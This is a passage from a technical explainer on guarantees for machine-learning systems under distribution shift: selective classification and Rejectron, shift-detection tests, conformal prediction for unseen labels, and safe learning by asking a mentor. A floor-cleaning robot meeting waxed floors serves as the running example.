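In case A, the total variation distance is 5%, so the robot's abstention rate in deployment is at most 5 percentage points higher than on familiar floors. Unlike the threshold method of Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, this bound doesn't require knowing what share of floors is new.

### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an algorithm called Rejectron meets these requirements. It has four steps:

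1. Fit a classifier h that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Search C for a rival rule that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many deployment inputs as possible. Count only the deployment inputs on which the system still answers.
3. If the rival disagrees with h on at most a share ε of the deployment inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, abstain from now on wherever the rival and h differ, and go back to step 2.

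An ordinary training program can search for the rival. Given n training inputs and n deployment inputs, an engineer makes a dataset with n + 1 copies of each training input, labelled as h labels it, and one copy of each deployment input that still gets an answer, with the opposite label. The rival is the rule that makes the fewest errors on this dataset, because disagreeing with h on one training input adds n + 1 errors, while disagreeing on every deployment input avoids at most n.

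In case A, suppose h labels a floor slippery if it detects the shine of water. The rule "slippery if there is shine or gloss" agrees with h on every training floor but disagrees on the 5% of deployment floors that are waxed. If ε is below 5%, the robot declines to answer on glossy floors in both worlds, though it doesn't need to in world 1.

Errors are rare because the correct rule f is itself a possible rival to h. Both fit the training data perfectly, so they agree there. If h answered more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs incorrectly, f would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search would have continued. Abstentions on familiar inputs are rare because no rival disagrees with h on a training input. The algorithm finishes within 1/ε rounds because each round removes more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs.

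With n examples of each kind, the full guarantee is that error_Q ≤ 2ε and rejection_P ≤ ε, where

ε = √( 8d ln(2n) / n ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

The number d is the *VC dimension* of C, the largest number of inputs that the rules in C can label in every possible way. It is 3 for linear rules that use two measurements, such as shine and gloss.

For δ = 5% and 100,000 floors of each kind, ε is about 5.5%. That is more than the share of waxed floors, so Rejectron stops without finding a large enough rival and the robot crosses the wax. The guarantee still holds because it allows errors on up to 10.9% of floors. With 10 million floors of each kind, ε falls to 0.64%, and the robot abstains on wax.

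An engineer with only 100,000 floors could choose a smaller ε. With ε = 1%, the robot would err on at most 1% of the deployment floors used to choose S, but the bound on how often it abstains on familiar floors would rise to about 10.6%.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some sets of rules, no method can keep the sum of the two rates below a constant times √(d/n). In ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, the error rate can be as low as roughly d/n. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as many labelled examples in PQ learning, but only about twice as many in ordinary learning.

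### Why the deployment data are necessary

Suppose the camera measures only brightness, and each rule in C labels a floor slippery if its brightness falls within a particular interval and safe otherwise. The robot has seen 1,000 training floors, all safe. The slippery interval could lie in any gap between their brightness values, and all the deployment floors could lie in that same gap. Without deployment data, the robot would have to abstain in every gap, and so on almost every floor.

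If the robot also has photographs of 1,000 deployment floors, it can answer in every gap that contains ten or fewer of them and abstain in the rest. A slippery interval that contains no training floor must fit inside a single gap, so the robot errs on at most ten of the 1,000 floors, or 1%.

This example also shows why Rejectron ignores small disagreements. For almost any new floor, C contains a rule that fits the training data and labels only a tiny range around that floor as slippery. Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that abstaining on every input whose label the training data don't determine can mean abstaining on everything, even if nothing has changed.

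The method needs deployment data, which limits where engineers can use it. The robot must photograph floors before it decides which ones to cross. The guarantee covers later floors from the same Q, but not floors with a new polish that appears after the robot has chosen S.

### Putting a price on abstention

Kalai and Kanade give each abstention a fixed cost c, where an error costs 1. Their method considers every rule in C that fits the training data and chooses abstentions that minimise the worst total cost under any of these rules. The expected cost per deployment input is then at most

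c × TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

Suppose a stop counts as a tenth of an error. With 100,000 floors of each kind and d = 3, the bound on the loss in case A is 0.1 × 5% + 0.1%, or about 0.006 per floor. A robot that recognised every waxed floor and stopped there would have a loss of 0.005 per floor, while one that ignored wax would have a loss of 0.05 per floor in world 2.

This result is much better than Rejectron's from the same amount of data, partly because the method minimises loss on the deployment data directly, without a separate limit on abstentions on P. However, the bound holds only on average over possible samples and still assumes that f belongs to C.

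### When no rule in the set is correct

In case B, a waxed dry floor and a plain dry floor give the same image but have different correct labels in world 2. No rule f can label both correctly, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Rejectron doesn't help, because any rule that labels waxed floors slippery also labels plain dry floors slippery. That contradicts the training data, so the rule can't be a rival. The robot therefore crosses every dry-looking floor and errs on 5% of all floors.

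The same thing happens in case A if C is too narrow. Suppose its rules can use the shine of water but not the gloss of wax. C then lacks the correct rule for world 2 and the rival that would have made the robot abstain. The result is the same whether an engineer left gloss out or feature collapse erased it from the representation the rules use.

| World 2 | Rival that disagrees about wax | What the robot does | Does the guarantee apply? |
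|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, rules can use gloss | Yes | Abstains on waxed floors if ε is below 5% | Yes |
| Case A, rules cannot use gloss | No | Crosses and slips | No, because C lacks the correct rule |
| Case B | No | Crosses and slips | No, because one image has two correct labels |

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, illustrate the problem with points whose true labels follow a curved boundary. Straight-line rules did not disagree about any of the new points. Rules with the right kind of curve disagreed about distant new points but not nearby ones, and more flexible rules disagreed about both. A larger C is therefore more likely to contain the correct rule, but it leads to more abstentions.

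Ginsberg and colleagues argue that models simpler than the true rule often do badly even on familiar data, so engineers are unlikely to deploy them. This offers little reassurance here, because a rule that cannot use gloss fits the training floors perfectly, so the training data contain no evidence that C is too narrow.

Some guarantees allow C to be slightly wrong. If some rule in C errs on at most a share η of both training and deployment inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can guarantee to keep both error and abstention below √(η/8). For η = 1%, that is 3.5%. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove a more detailed bound. Let λ_train and λ_test be the training and deployment errors that add up to λ in the domain adaptation bound. If the system may abstain on a share r of familiar inputs,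 then

error_Q ≤ λ_test + (λ_train + lowest training error in C) / r + ε.

In case B of world 2, λ_train is zero and λ_test is 5%, so the bound is 5% + ε, but calculating it, like calculating λ, requires deployment labels. Small training errors can also greatly increase the bound. If the best rule errs on 1% of training floors and r is 5%, the middle term alone is 2%/5% = 40%.

### How much computation is needed

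With 100,000 floors of each kind, each search for a rival may use about 10 billion examples. Engineers can give training examples more weight instead of copying them. A harder problem is that Rejectron needs a program that finds the best rule in C even when no rule fits the data perfectly. For many simple sets of rules, this is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

The Slice-and-Dice algorithm in Kalai and Kanade (2021), *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, needs somewhat less. It separates the inputs that h labels 0 from those it labels 1. Within each group, it trains classifiers to flag deployment inputs while flagging almost no training inputs, then abstains on whatever they flag. Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning is exactly as hard as this kind of learning with one-sided errors. A fast PQ learner for rules as simple as "all of these conditions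 hold" would solve a long-standing open problem in ordinary learning.

Faster algorithms are possible if engineers know the form of the training distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) assumes, for example, that the measurements are independent and each follow a bell curve. Its algorithm repeatedly finds regions that contain far more deployment inputs than this distribution would produce, and abstains there. For linear rules with a fixed error target, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of measurements.

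The algorithm of Chandrasekaran and colleagues uses h's labels when looking for such regions. This makes it exponentially faster than earlier methods for several kinds of rules, including lists of alternatives such as "wet and tiled, or glossy". But every measurement varies in the training distributions of their main examples, so these results don't directly cover gloss, which was zero on every training floor.

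A learner can also accept or reject the whole deployment dataset instead of judging each input. Early algorithms could reject a dataset after a tiny shift, and Goel and colleagues made them tolerate moderate ones. But *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that without assumptions about the training distribution, judging whole datasets is no easier than PQ learning. An algorithm that rejects a dataset must have distinguished it from the training data, and using that ability repeatedly can identify which inputs to reject. The paper also shows that linear rules can be learned efficiently if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the deployment data.

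### Tests for harmful shift

Engineers often want to know whether to withdraw a deployed model altogether. Ginsberg and colleagues adapted Rejectron's search for rivals into the Detectron, which tests for changes in the data that could cause errors. It trains up to five rival models in turn to match the original on its training data and disagree with it on a small deployment sample. Flexible networks can learn to disagree about almost anything, so the test also measures how much rivals disagree on new data from the same source as the training data. It raises an alarm if the rivals disagree unusually often on the deployment sample. A second version raises an alarm if their combined predictions are unusually uncertain.

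The table gives the share of shifted samples that the second version detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The best other method for each sample size is in brackets.

| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs similar to CIFAR-10 | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| Heart patients from other databases | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |

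These results are impressive for such small samples, but in each test the whole sample came from the new source. When only 5% of floors are waxed, a sample of ten contains no waxed floor 60% of the time.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) developed D3M, which generates rivals by randomly varying the network's last layer and doesn't need to store the training data or train new rivals during deployment. In a test on hospital records, a model that predicted deaths within 14 days lost little accuracy over time, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, its performance fell and D3M detected the change. On the heart data, D3M's detection rate from 50 patients varied widely, averaging 69% with a standard deviation of 33 points.

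All of D3M's rivals use the same representation, so they cannot disagree about wax if that representation does not encode gloss. D3M's proofs also depend on assumptions about how the data change. The proofs guarantee few alarms for harmless changes and reliable alarms for harmful ones, but waxed floors look the same in worlds 1 and 2. A test without labels must therefore raise alarms equally often in both worlds and cannot meet both guarantees, so the assumptions have to exclude at least one of the two worlds.

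### Keeping the promise by never answering

If the cleaners wax the entire building, every deployment floor is new in case A. The total variation distance is then 100%, so the limit on abstentions in deployment permits any number of them. The robot can keep its PQ guarantee by stopping in front of every floor, even in world 1, where all of them are safe. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of actions and calls a policy that always stops "trivially sound but useless".

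Engineers need no labels to measure how often a system abstains, but the average can hide large differences between groups. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning for tasks such as classifying gender from photographs, where commercial systems have been highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because they were trained mostly on light-skinned ones. A system that abstained on those faces would make fewer errors but would still serve dark-skinned people worse than others. Ginsberg and colleagues found that the Detectron quickly raised an alarm when a model trained on light-skinned celebrities received pictures of people with other skin tones. Both groups recommend collecting more diverse training data instead of relying on abstention or alarms.

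## Which error rates can be controlled for outcomes never seen before?

A selective classifier gives either one answer or none. A system can also give a *prediction set*, a list of labels such as "safe or slippery", which is correct if it contains the true label. *Conformal prediction* chooses these sets so that they omit the true label at most a chosen share α of the time. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) that the method works with any model, although a bad model leads to large sets.

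Suppose biologists photograph insects from a stream and want sets that contain the right species 90% of the time, so α = 10%. The simplest version, *split* conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on some of the labelled photographs.
2. For each of the n remaining photographs, the *calibration* set, compute a score that is higher when the true species fits the classifier's output less well. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave the true species.
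3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the threshold q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With 999 photographs, k is 900.
4. For a new photograph, list every species whose score is at most q. If q is 0.85, the list contains every species with a probability of at least 15%.

The proof requires the calibration photographs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The score of the new photograph's true species is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. Without ties, it is at most q exactly when its rank is k or lower, so

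probability that the set contains the true species = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the example this is 900/1,000. Ties can only raise it.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all photographs. If 5% of the photographs show rare species, the prediction sets can omit the correct species for every one of them and still meet the guarantee.

### How often is the next label new?

The proof assumes that step 4 considers every possible species, but a program can list only the species in its labelled data, so its sets cannot contain a new one. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, show that if the next label is new with probability m, ordinary sets contain the true label with probability between 1 − α − m and 1 − m. In one of their examples, the next label still has a 50% chance of being new after 100 records, so sets with a nominal coverage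 of 90% contain the true label at most 50% of the time.

The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, approximates m, the probability that the next record has a label not seen before. It equals M₁/n, where M₁ is the number of labels seen exactly once among n records. If 30 species appear exactly once among 1,000 insect records, the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is about 3%.

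This follows from considering the next insect together with the 1,000 already recorded. Its species is new exactly when no other insect among the 1,001 belongs to it. Each insect is equally likely to have come last, so the chance of a new species equals the expected share of the 1,001 insects whose species appears only once. The first 1,000 records suggest that this share is about 3%.

Xie and colleagues turn the estimate into a test of whether the next label is new. Its p-value, which counts as evidence against a new label when it is small, is

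p = (M₁ + 1) / (n + 1) = 31/1,001 ≈ 3.1%.

They prove that for any limit u,

probability that the label is new and p ≤ u is at most u.

Let R be the share of all n + 1 records whose labels appear once. R does not depend on the order of the records, so given R, the last label is new with probability R. If it is new, p equals R. A new label with p ≤ u can therefore occur only when R ≤ u, and then it occurs with probability R.

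This p-value is the same for every insect. Xie and colleagues also give a version that uses the photographs. They train a program on the species seen at least twice, and it scores how much any other insect looks like them. The p-value becomes

(1 + number of once-seen insects that look at least as familiar as the new one) / (n + 1),

which ranges from 1/1,001 to 31/1,001 in the example.

### A symbol for all unseen labels

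The method of Xie and colleagues, *conformal Good–Turing classification*, adds an extra symbol to the prediction set that stands for every unseen label. A set that contains this "joker" is correct whenever the true label is new. The method divides the permitted error α into three parts, one for each way a set can be wrong:

- α_class, for a known label that the ordinary conformal set leaves out.
- α_unseen, for a new label when the set lacks the joker. The method leaves the joker out if the p-value above is at most α_unseen.
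- α_seen, for a known label when the set contains only the joker. This can happen if a similar test finds strong evidence against every known label.

Each kind of error has at most the probability assigned to it, so the total is at most α.

The biologists might choose 8%, 2% and 0%. The method then leaves the joker out if at most 19 of the 30 once-seen insects look at least as familiar as the new one. An insect from a new species is exchangeable with those 30, so this happens with probability 20/31, and the sets miss about 65% of insects from new species. This is consistent with the guarantee, because 65% of 3.1% is 2% of all insects. If α_unseen were 4%, the joker would never appear and the sets would miss every new species. A better familiarity score would not lower the share missed in either case, but it would put the joker in fewer sets for known species.

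In practice, Xie and colleagues choose the division of α from the data and use the Good–Turing estimate to make the sets smaller. They also reserve rare labels for training, since a classifier cannot learn a species whose only photograph is in the calibration set. This version has a weaker guarantee, because the adjustment based on the estimate is valid only in the limit of large samples and only experiments support the data-driven division.

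The first experiments used simulated data with 2,000 records and infinitely many possible labels. The chance of a new label ranged from under 1% to about 43%. As new labels became more common, the coverage of ordinary sets fell below the 90% target, while the new method's coverage stayed close to it. But when new labels were rarest, the new method's sets never included the joker, so they missed every new label.

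Xie and colleagues then used photographs of 2,000 celebrities and a target of 80%. With few labelled photographs, many people in the test set were new, and ordinary sets missed the target. The new method met the target with 2,000 to 6,000 labelled photographs, and included the joker less often as the number grew. It sometimes included the joker for people it had already seen, because its test could not always distinguish them from new people.

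*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) applies the same idea to generative models, where the correct answer may be one the model has not yet produced. Its method keeps drawing answers until another draw would barely reduce the estimated probability of unseen answers.

### Rare labels and changed environments

The 3% estimate applies to insects that the biologists collect from the same stream, in the same season and in the same way. Half the insects in another stream could belong to new species, and the biologists could not tell this from the 1,000 records.

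Suppose the robot's training data consist of 1,000 floors labelled "plain" or "wet", with hundreds of each. No label appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero and the p-value is 1/1,001. This is below an α_unseen of 2%, so the joker never appears, although 5% of deployment floors are waxed. If a few floors had always had unusual coatings, some of those coatings would probably have appeared exactly once in the records and raised the estimate. The estimate measures how varied the old source is, so it can't reflect a change that happens after the records end, such as a cleaning company starting to use wax. Xie and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

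### False alarms and detection

Conformal methods can also test whether an input is unusual, without predicting its label. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start with any detector that gives unusual inputs lower scores, and with n familiar inputs that it has not trained on. The *conformal p-value* of a new input is

p = (1 + number of familiar inputs that score as low or lower) / (n + 1).

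Suppose the robot has 999 calibration floors and flags any floor with p ≤ 5%, meaning that at most 49 calibration floors look at least as unusual. A familiar floor is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

This proof does not involve new inputs, so the bound on false alarms holds whatever those inputs are. For the same reason, it gives no bound on detection, which depends entirely on the score. A detector that assigns random scores satisfies the false-alarm bound but catches only 5% of waxed floors, and one that scores waxed floors as more ordinary than bare tiles may catch none.

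The bound also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 999 floors, the false-alarm rate would typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of 5%. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but tests that use them can detect fewer unfamiliar floors. Both kinds of p-value are valid only if familiar floors still look as they did during calibration.

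A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 floors are waxed, a detector that catches every waxed floor and has a 5% false-alarm rate would flag those 50 plus about 48 of the 950 familiar ones. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged floors below a chosen level. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) aims to bound the actual share instead of its average. Neither requirement ensures that a robot detects waxed floors, since a robot that flags nothing satisfies both.

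### Adjusting the sets after every error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a guarantee that does not need exchangeability. Their method makes one prediction per round, learns the true outcome and adjusts the next set. Let α be the target miss rate, α_t the level that the method uses to build the set in round t, and err_t equal to 1 if that set misses and 0 if it does not. Then

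α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which tends to make the next set larger. A correct set raises it by 0.0005. The level therefore stays steady only if there are nine correct sets for every miss.

After T rounds, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

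The proof relies on the level always staying between −γ and 1 + γ. If the level falls below 0, the method outputs the set of all possible outcomes, which cannot miss, so the level rises again. If the level exceeds 1, the set is empty and certain to miss, so the level falls. The total change in the level is γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses, so that difference is bounded too.

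*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) uses a tighter limit of (α + γ)/γ, or 21 in this example, on the number of misses above the target. This allows at most 121 misses in 1,000 rounds, even if an adversary chooses the data.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. For Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, sets with a fixed level often failed to contain the actual volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive sets stayed near 90% coverage, as they did for the other stocks.

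This guarantee holds even in case B of world 2. Suppose 5% of floors are waxed at random and the robot must keep its long-run misses to 1% of all floors. Its sets must then include "slippery" for at least 80% of the waxed floors. Because the robot cannot tell waxed floors from plain dry ones, it has to answer "safe or slippery" for about 80% of all dry-looking floors.

### Outcomes have to be revealed

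The update rule requires feedback on whether each prediction set contained the true label. A robot that avoids every floor whose set includes "slippery" never observes whether those floors were slippery.

Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, show how much this matters. If a share π of outcomes comes to light and the sets miss a share m of those, the overall miss rate can be anywhere from

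πm to πm + (1 − π).

If only 20% of outcomes are observed and 10% of those are errors, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 82%, and more data of the same kind can't narrow that range. The observed error rate is representative if the observed outcomes are a random sample, but a robot that learns only from floors it chose to cross doesn't have one.

The proof also requires a set that cannot miss. For a numerical outcome, this is the whole number line, which includes values nobody has seen. For labels, the set must contain every known label plus something like the joker. If 15% of outcomes had new labels and the sets had no joker, the miss rate could never fall below 15%, however low the level was set. Tu and Giesecke replace the whole number line with a finite range to make the sets more informative, so their long-run guarantee also assumes that this range misses less often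 than the target rate.

### Errors can cluster

The bound limits the number of misses but not when they happen. Suppose the level is 0.1 when the environment changes so much that every ordinary set misses. With γ = 0.005, it can take 23 misses in a row before the level falls below zero and the set includes everything. With γ = 0.05 it takes three, but every outcome then moves the level ten times as far. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) describes the same trade-off, in which small steps make the method adapt slowly and large ones make set sizes unstable.

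No method can avoid the first miss without giving up useful predictions. Fang proves that if a method predicts a bounded range for a numerical outcome, an unforeseen change can make that range miss with probability close to 1. Fang therefore guarantees that, with high probability, the running average of the true miss probabilities stays at or below a target at every point in time. Any method with this guarantee must almost always begin with sets that contain every possible number, because one early miss could push the average above the target. For a target of 10%, it must do this for the first nine rounds.

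Strict control of the average also has a drawback when the data are stable. A perfectly calibrated method with a 10% miss rate would make about 1,000 misses in 10,000 rounds, give or take 30. A method that must keep the count closer to 1,000 sometimes has to make its sets too large or too small. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that this drawback becomes significant when the gap between the observed rate and the target must shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The adaptive method with a constant step size meets this stricter requirement, and its coverage keeps fluctuating even on stable data.

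Misses can also concentrate in one kind of situation. If the target is 10% and 5% of floors are waxed, the sets can miss every waxed floor indefinitely and still meet the target. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that controls the rate separately within groups of inputs that an engineer lists in advance. In case A, "glossy floors" could be such a group if the engineer thought to list it. In case B, no group of images separates the waxed floors from the plain dry ones.

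### Useless sets can satisfy the bound

A method can reach a long-run miss rate of 10% without using the data. Bastani and colleagues describe one that outputs all possible labels in 90% of rounds and an empty set in the rest. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a version with the empty sets at the end. Over 1,000 rounds, the first 900 sets all contain the true label and the last 100 all miss it.

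The adaptive method's own guarantee also allows useless sets. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024) point out in *Beyond Conformal Predictors* that its proof requires only that the set be full at levels of 0 or below and empty at levels of 1 or above, so the sets at levels in between could be completely random. Bastani and colleagues rule out alternating between full and empty sets by requiring the right miss rate separately among rounds that use similar thresholds q. The rounds with full sets would have a miss rate of 0% and those with empty sets 100%, instead of the required 10%.

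## What can be guaranteed when a mistake cannot be undone?

The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès enlarges its prediction sets after a miss. If the miss sends the robot down a staircase, the larger set comes too late. Most guarantees for systems that learn while acting have the same weakness. They ensure only that total *regret*, here the gap between the agent's total reward and that of a good *policy* (a rule for choosing actions), grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. A robot with a regret of √T could make 100 mistakes on its first 10,000 floors and 1,000 on its first million. Its mistake rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, as the guarantee requires, but only if it can carry on after each mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm.

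A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the problem with an agent that has two actions. One leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). The agent can't tell which is which, and it can't try both because there is no way back. Some definitions of regret don't count entering Hell as a mistake, because they compare the agent with the best policy from its current state onwards. An agent in Hell then has zero regret, since every action there is equally bad.

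Other guarantees assume that someone regularly resets the agent or that it starts with a safe policy. Without either, the agent needs help from someone who knows more.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

In the 2024 model, the agent sees a situation x in each round and either picks an action or asks a *mentor*, such as a human supervisor, who shows what they would do. Let s_t(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t after action a, given that none has happened so far. The probability of getting through all T rounds is the product

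s_1(x_1, a_1) × s_2(x_2, a_2) × … × s_T(x_T, a_T).

Small risks add up quickly when the chances of surviving each floor are multiplied together. A robot with a 99.9% chance of surviving each floor has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 floors. To have a 99% chance of surviving all 1,000, it must keep the risk per floor to about 1 in 100,000.

Regret is now the mentor's product of survival probabilities minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret, not the average, to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds. The engineer tunes the agent to a chosen T, so the bound compares missions of increasing length and does not imply that the risk disappears late in a single mission. The agent never observes the survival probabilities, because it can see only whether a catastrophe has happened. It learns only from the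 mentor's answers.

To decide when to ask, the agent has to carry knowledge from one situation to another. The assumption that allows this is *local generalization*. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for some constant L and all situations x and x′,

|s_t(x, m(x)) − s_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

If L is 1 and two situations are 0.01 apart, reusing the mentor's answer from one situation in the other adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

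### Constant questions or near-certain catastrophe

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent must in general keep asking questions at a constant rate to avoid near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1, even if the agent knows L and every future situation in advance.

To see why, suppose floors differ only in brightness, from 0 to 1, and divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other is safe at the edges and riskiest in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with probability 1 in 20,000 if L = 1. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing the right action in one section doesn't help identify the right action in the next.

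An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million floors leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and picks the wrong action in about half of them. It therefore takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each. Its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have survived for certain.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The construction works because the mentor's policy can switch between actions arbitrarily often. The result is much better if the agent knows a limited set of policies that includes the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues prove a guarantee under either of these conditions:

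- The set of policies has a finite VC dimension d, and situations are not too concentrated. Each comes from a distribution that gives any region at most 1/σ times the probability that a uniform distribution would.
- The set has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on even the best learner when it predicts the mentor's actions and sees the right answer each time. The situations can then be arbitrary.

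The requirement of a finite Littlestone dimension rules out even policies of the form "stop if the gloss exceeds some level", because an adversary can keep choosing levels between those the learner has already seen.

The algorithm combines ordinary learning with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. Give each candidate policy a weight.
2. In each round, pick a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and note the action it proposes.
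3. Find the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it is farther away than a set threshold, ask the mentor and copy the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
4. Also ask at random now and then, and lower the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor.

The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits what each one costs. When the agent takes a wrong action, the mentor must have chosen the same action in a situation within the threshold. The total added risk is therefore at most

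number of mistakes × L × threshold.

With n measurements per situation, the expected regret is at most a constant times

(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T.

The number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and other factors. For a million floors and two measurements, the two powers of T are 0.06 and 251,000. With ten measurements they are 0.52 and 720,000, so the robot would ask on most floors and still have little protection. The result shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but the bound is useless for photographs with thousands of pixels.

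Asking a mentor is still an attractive option for the robot in case A. When it first meets a glossy floor, no past situation is similar enough, so it asks. A mentor who knows what wax does will cross in world 1 and stop in world 2, and the robot can apply that answer to similar floors from then on. One question thus settles whether to cross, which no amount of the original training data could do. The robot doesn't have to learn how dangerous wax is, because the algorithm uses only the mentor's actions.

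### Two floors at distance zero

In case B of world 2, local generalization is false. Let x be the image of a waxed dry floor and x′ the image of a plain one. The images are identical, so the distance between them is zero. The mentor would stop at the waxed floor and cross the plain one, so the assumption requires

|s(x, stop) − s(x, cross)| ≤ L × 0 = 0.

If crossing wax near a staircase leads to a fall 10% of the time, the left side is 0.1, and no value of L satisfies the inequality. The model also defines the mentor's policy as a function of x, which is impossible here.

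The robot asks the mentor about the first dry-looking floor it meets. If that floor is plain, the mentor crosses it. Every later dry-looking floor, waxed or not, is then at distance zero from the first, so the distance check never prompts another question about one when the robot proposes to cross. Random questions sometimes reveal a waxed floor, but crossing is right for most dry-looking floors, so the policies that cross keep the most weight. If 5% of all floors are waxed and a tenth of the crossings on waxed floors end in a fall, the risk of a fall is 0.5% per floor, and the chance of getting through 1,000 floors without one is 0.7%.

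Showing the mentor only the robot's camera image would make the answers consistent, but it would not make the robot safe, because the guarantee is only that the robot does nearly as well as its mentor. The mentor would then either cross the wax and fall too, or stop at every floor that looks dry.

Plaut and colleagues defend local generalization by noting that x can be any encoding of the situation. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, an encoding that placed the two spots far apart would still satisfy the assumption. The agent doesn't need the encoding itself, only the distance between the current situation and relevant past ones. But they acknowledge that knowing this distance amounts to having a perfect novelty detector, which nobody has. If feature collapse gives waxed and plain floors the same representation,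 a robot that measures distances in that representation fails in case A as well. In case B, no encoding of the image can separate the two floors.

Engineers can't drop the assumption either, because the 2024 paper proves that without it, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even if the set of policies has a finite VC dimension and situations are not too concentrated.

### When actions change what comes next

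The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations, so it leaves out how one action leads to the next situation, which the 2025 paper adds. The agent and the mentor start in the same state but can then reach different ones, and regret is the difference between their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is T − 1, nearly the maximum.

Plaut and colleagues split this regret into the loss from ending up in worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states that the agent reaches. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a mistake that changes the next state can reduce the total later reward by at most about T. They prove that if an algorithm keeps the total added risk of catastrophe below R in the earlier model, its regret here is at most (T + 1) × R.

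With a similar algorithm to the one above, regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again leaving out other factors, so both shrink as a share of T. Earlier guarantees with a mentor required a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about every one. The new result allows infinitely many states, but the shares shrink very slowly. With ten measurements (n = 10) and a million rounds, this power of T is still 53% of T. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve the bounds considerably, because the agent would not have to explore the whole space by asking questions.

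The proof assumes that the agent observes the complete state, which the robot cannot do in case B. It also assumes that knowledge about what happens next carries over between nearby states.

### Imitation that stops under changed dynamics

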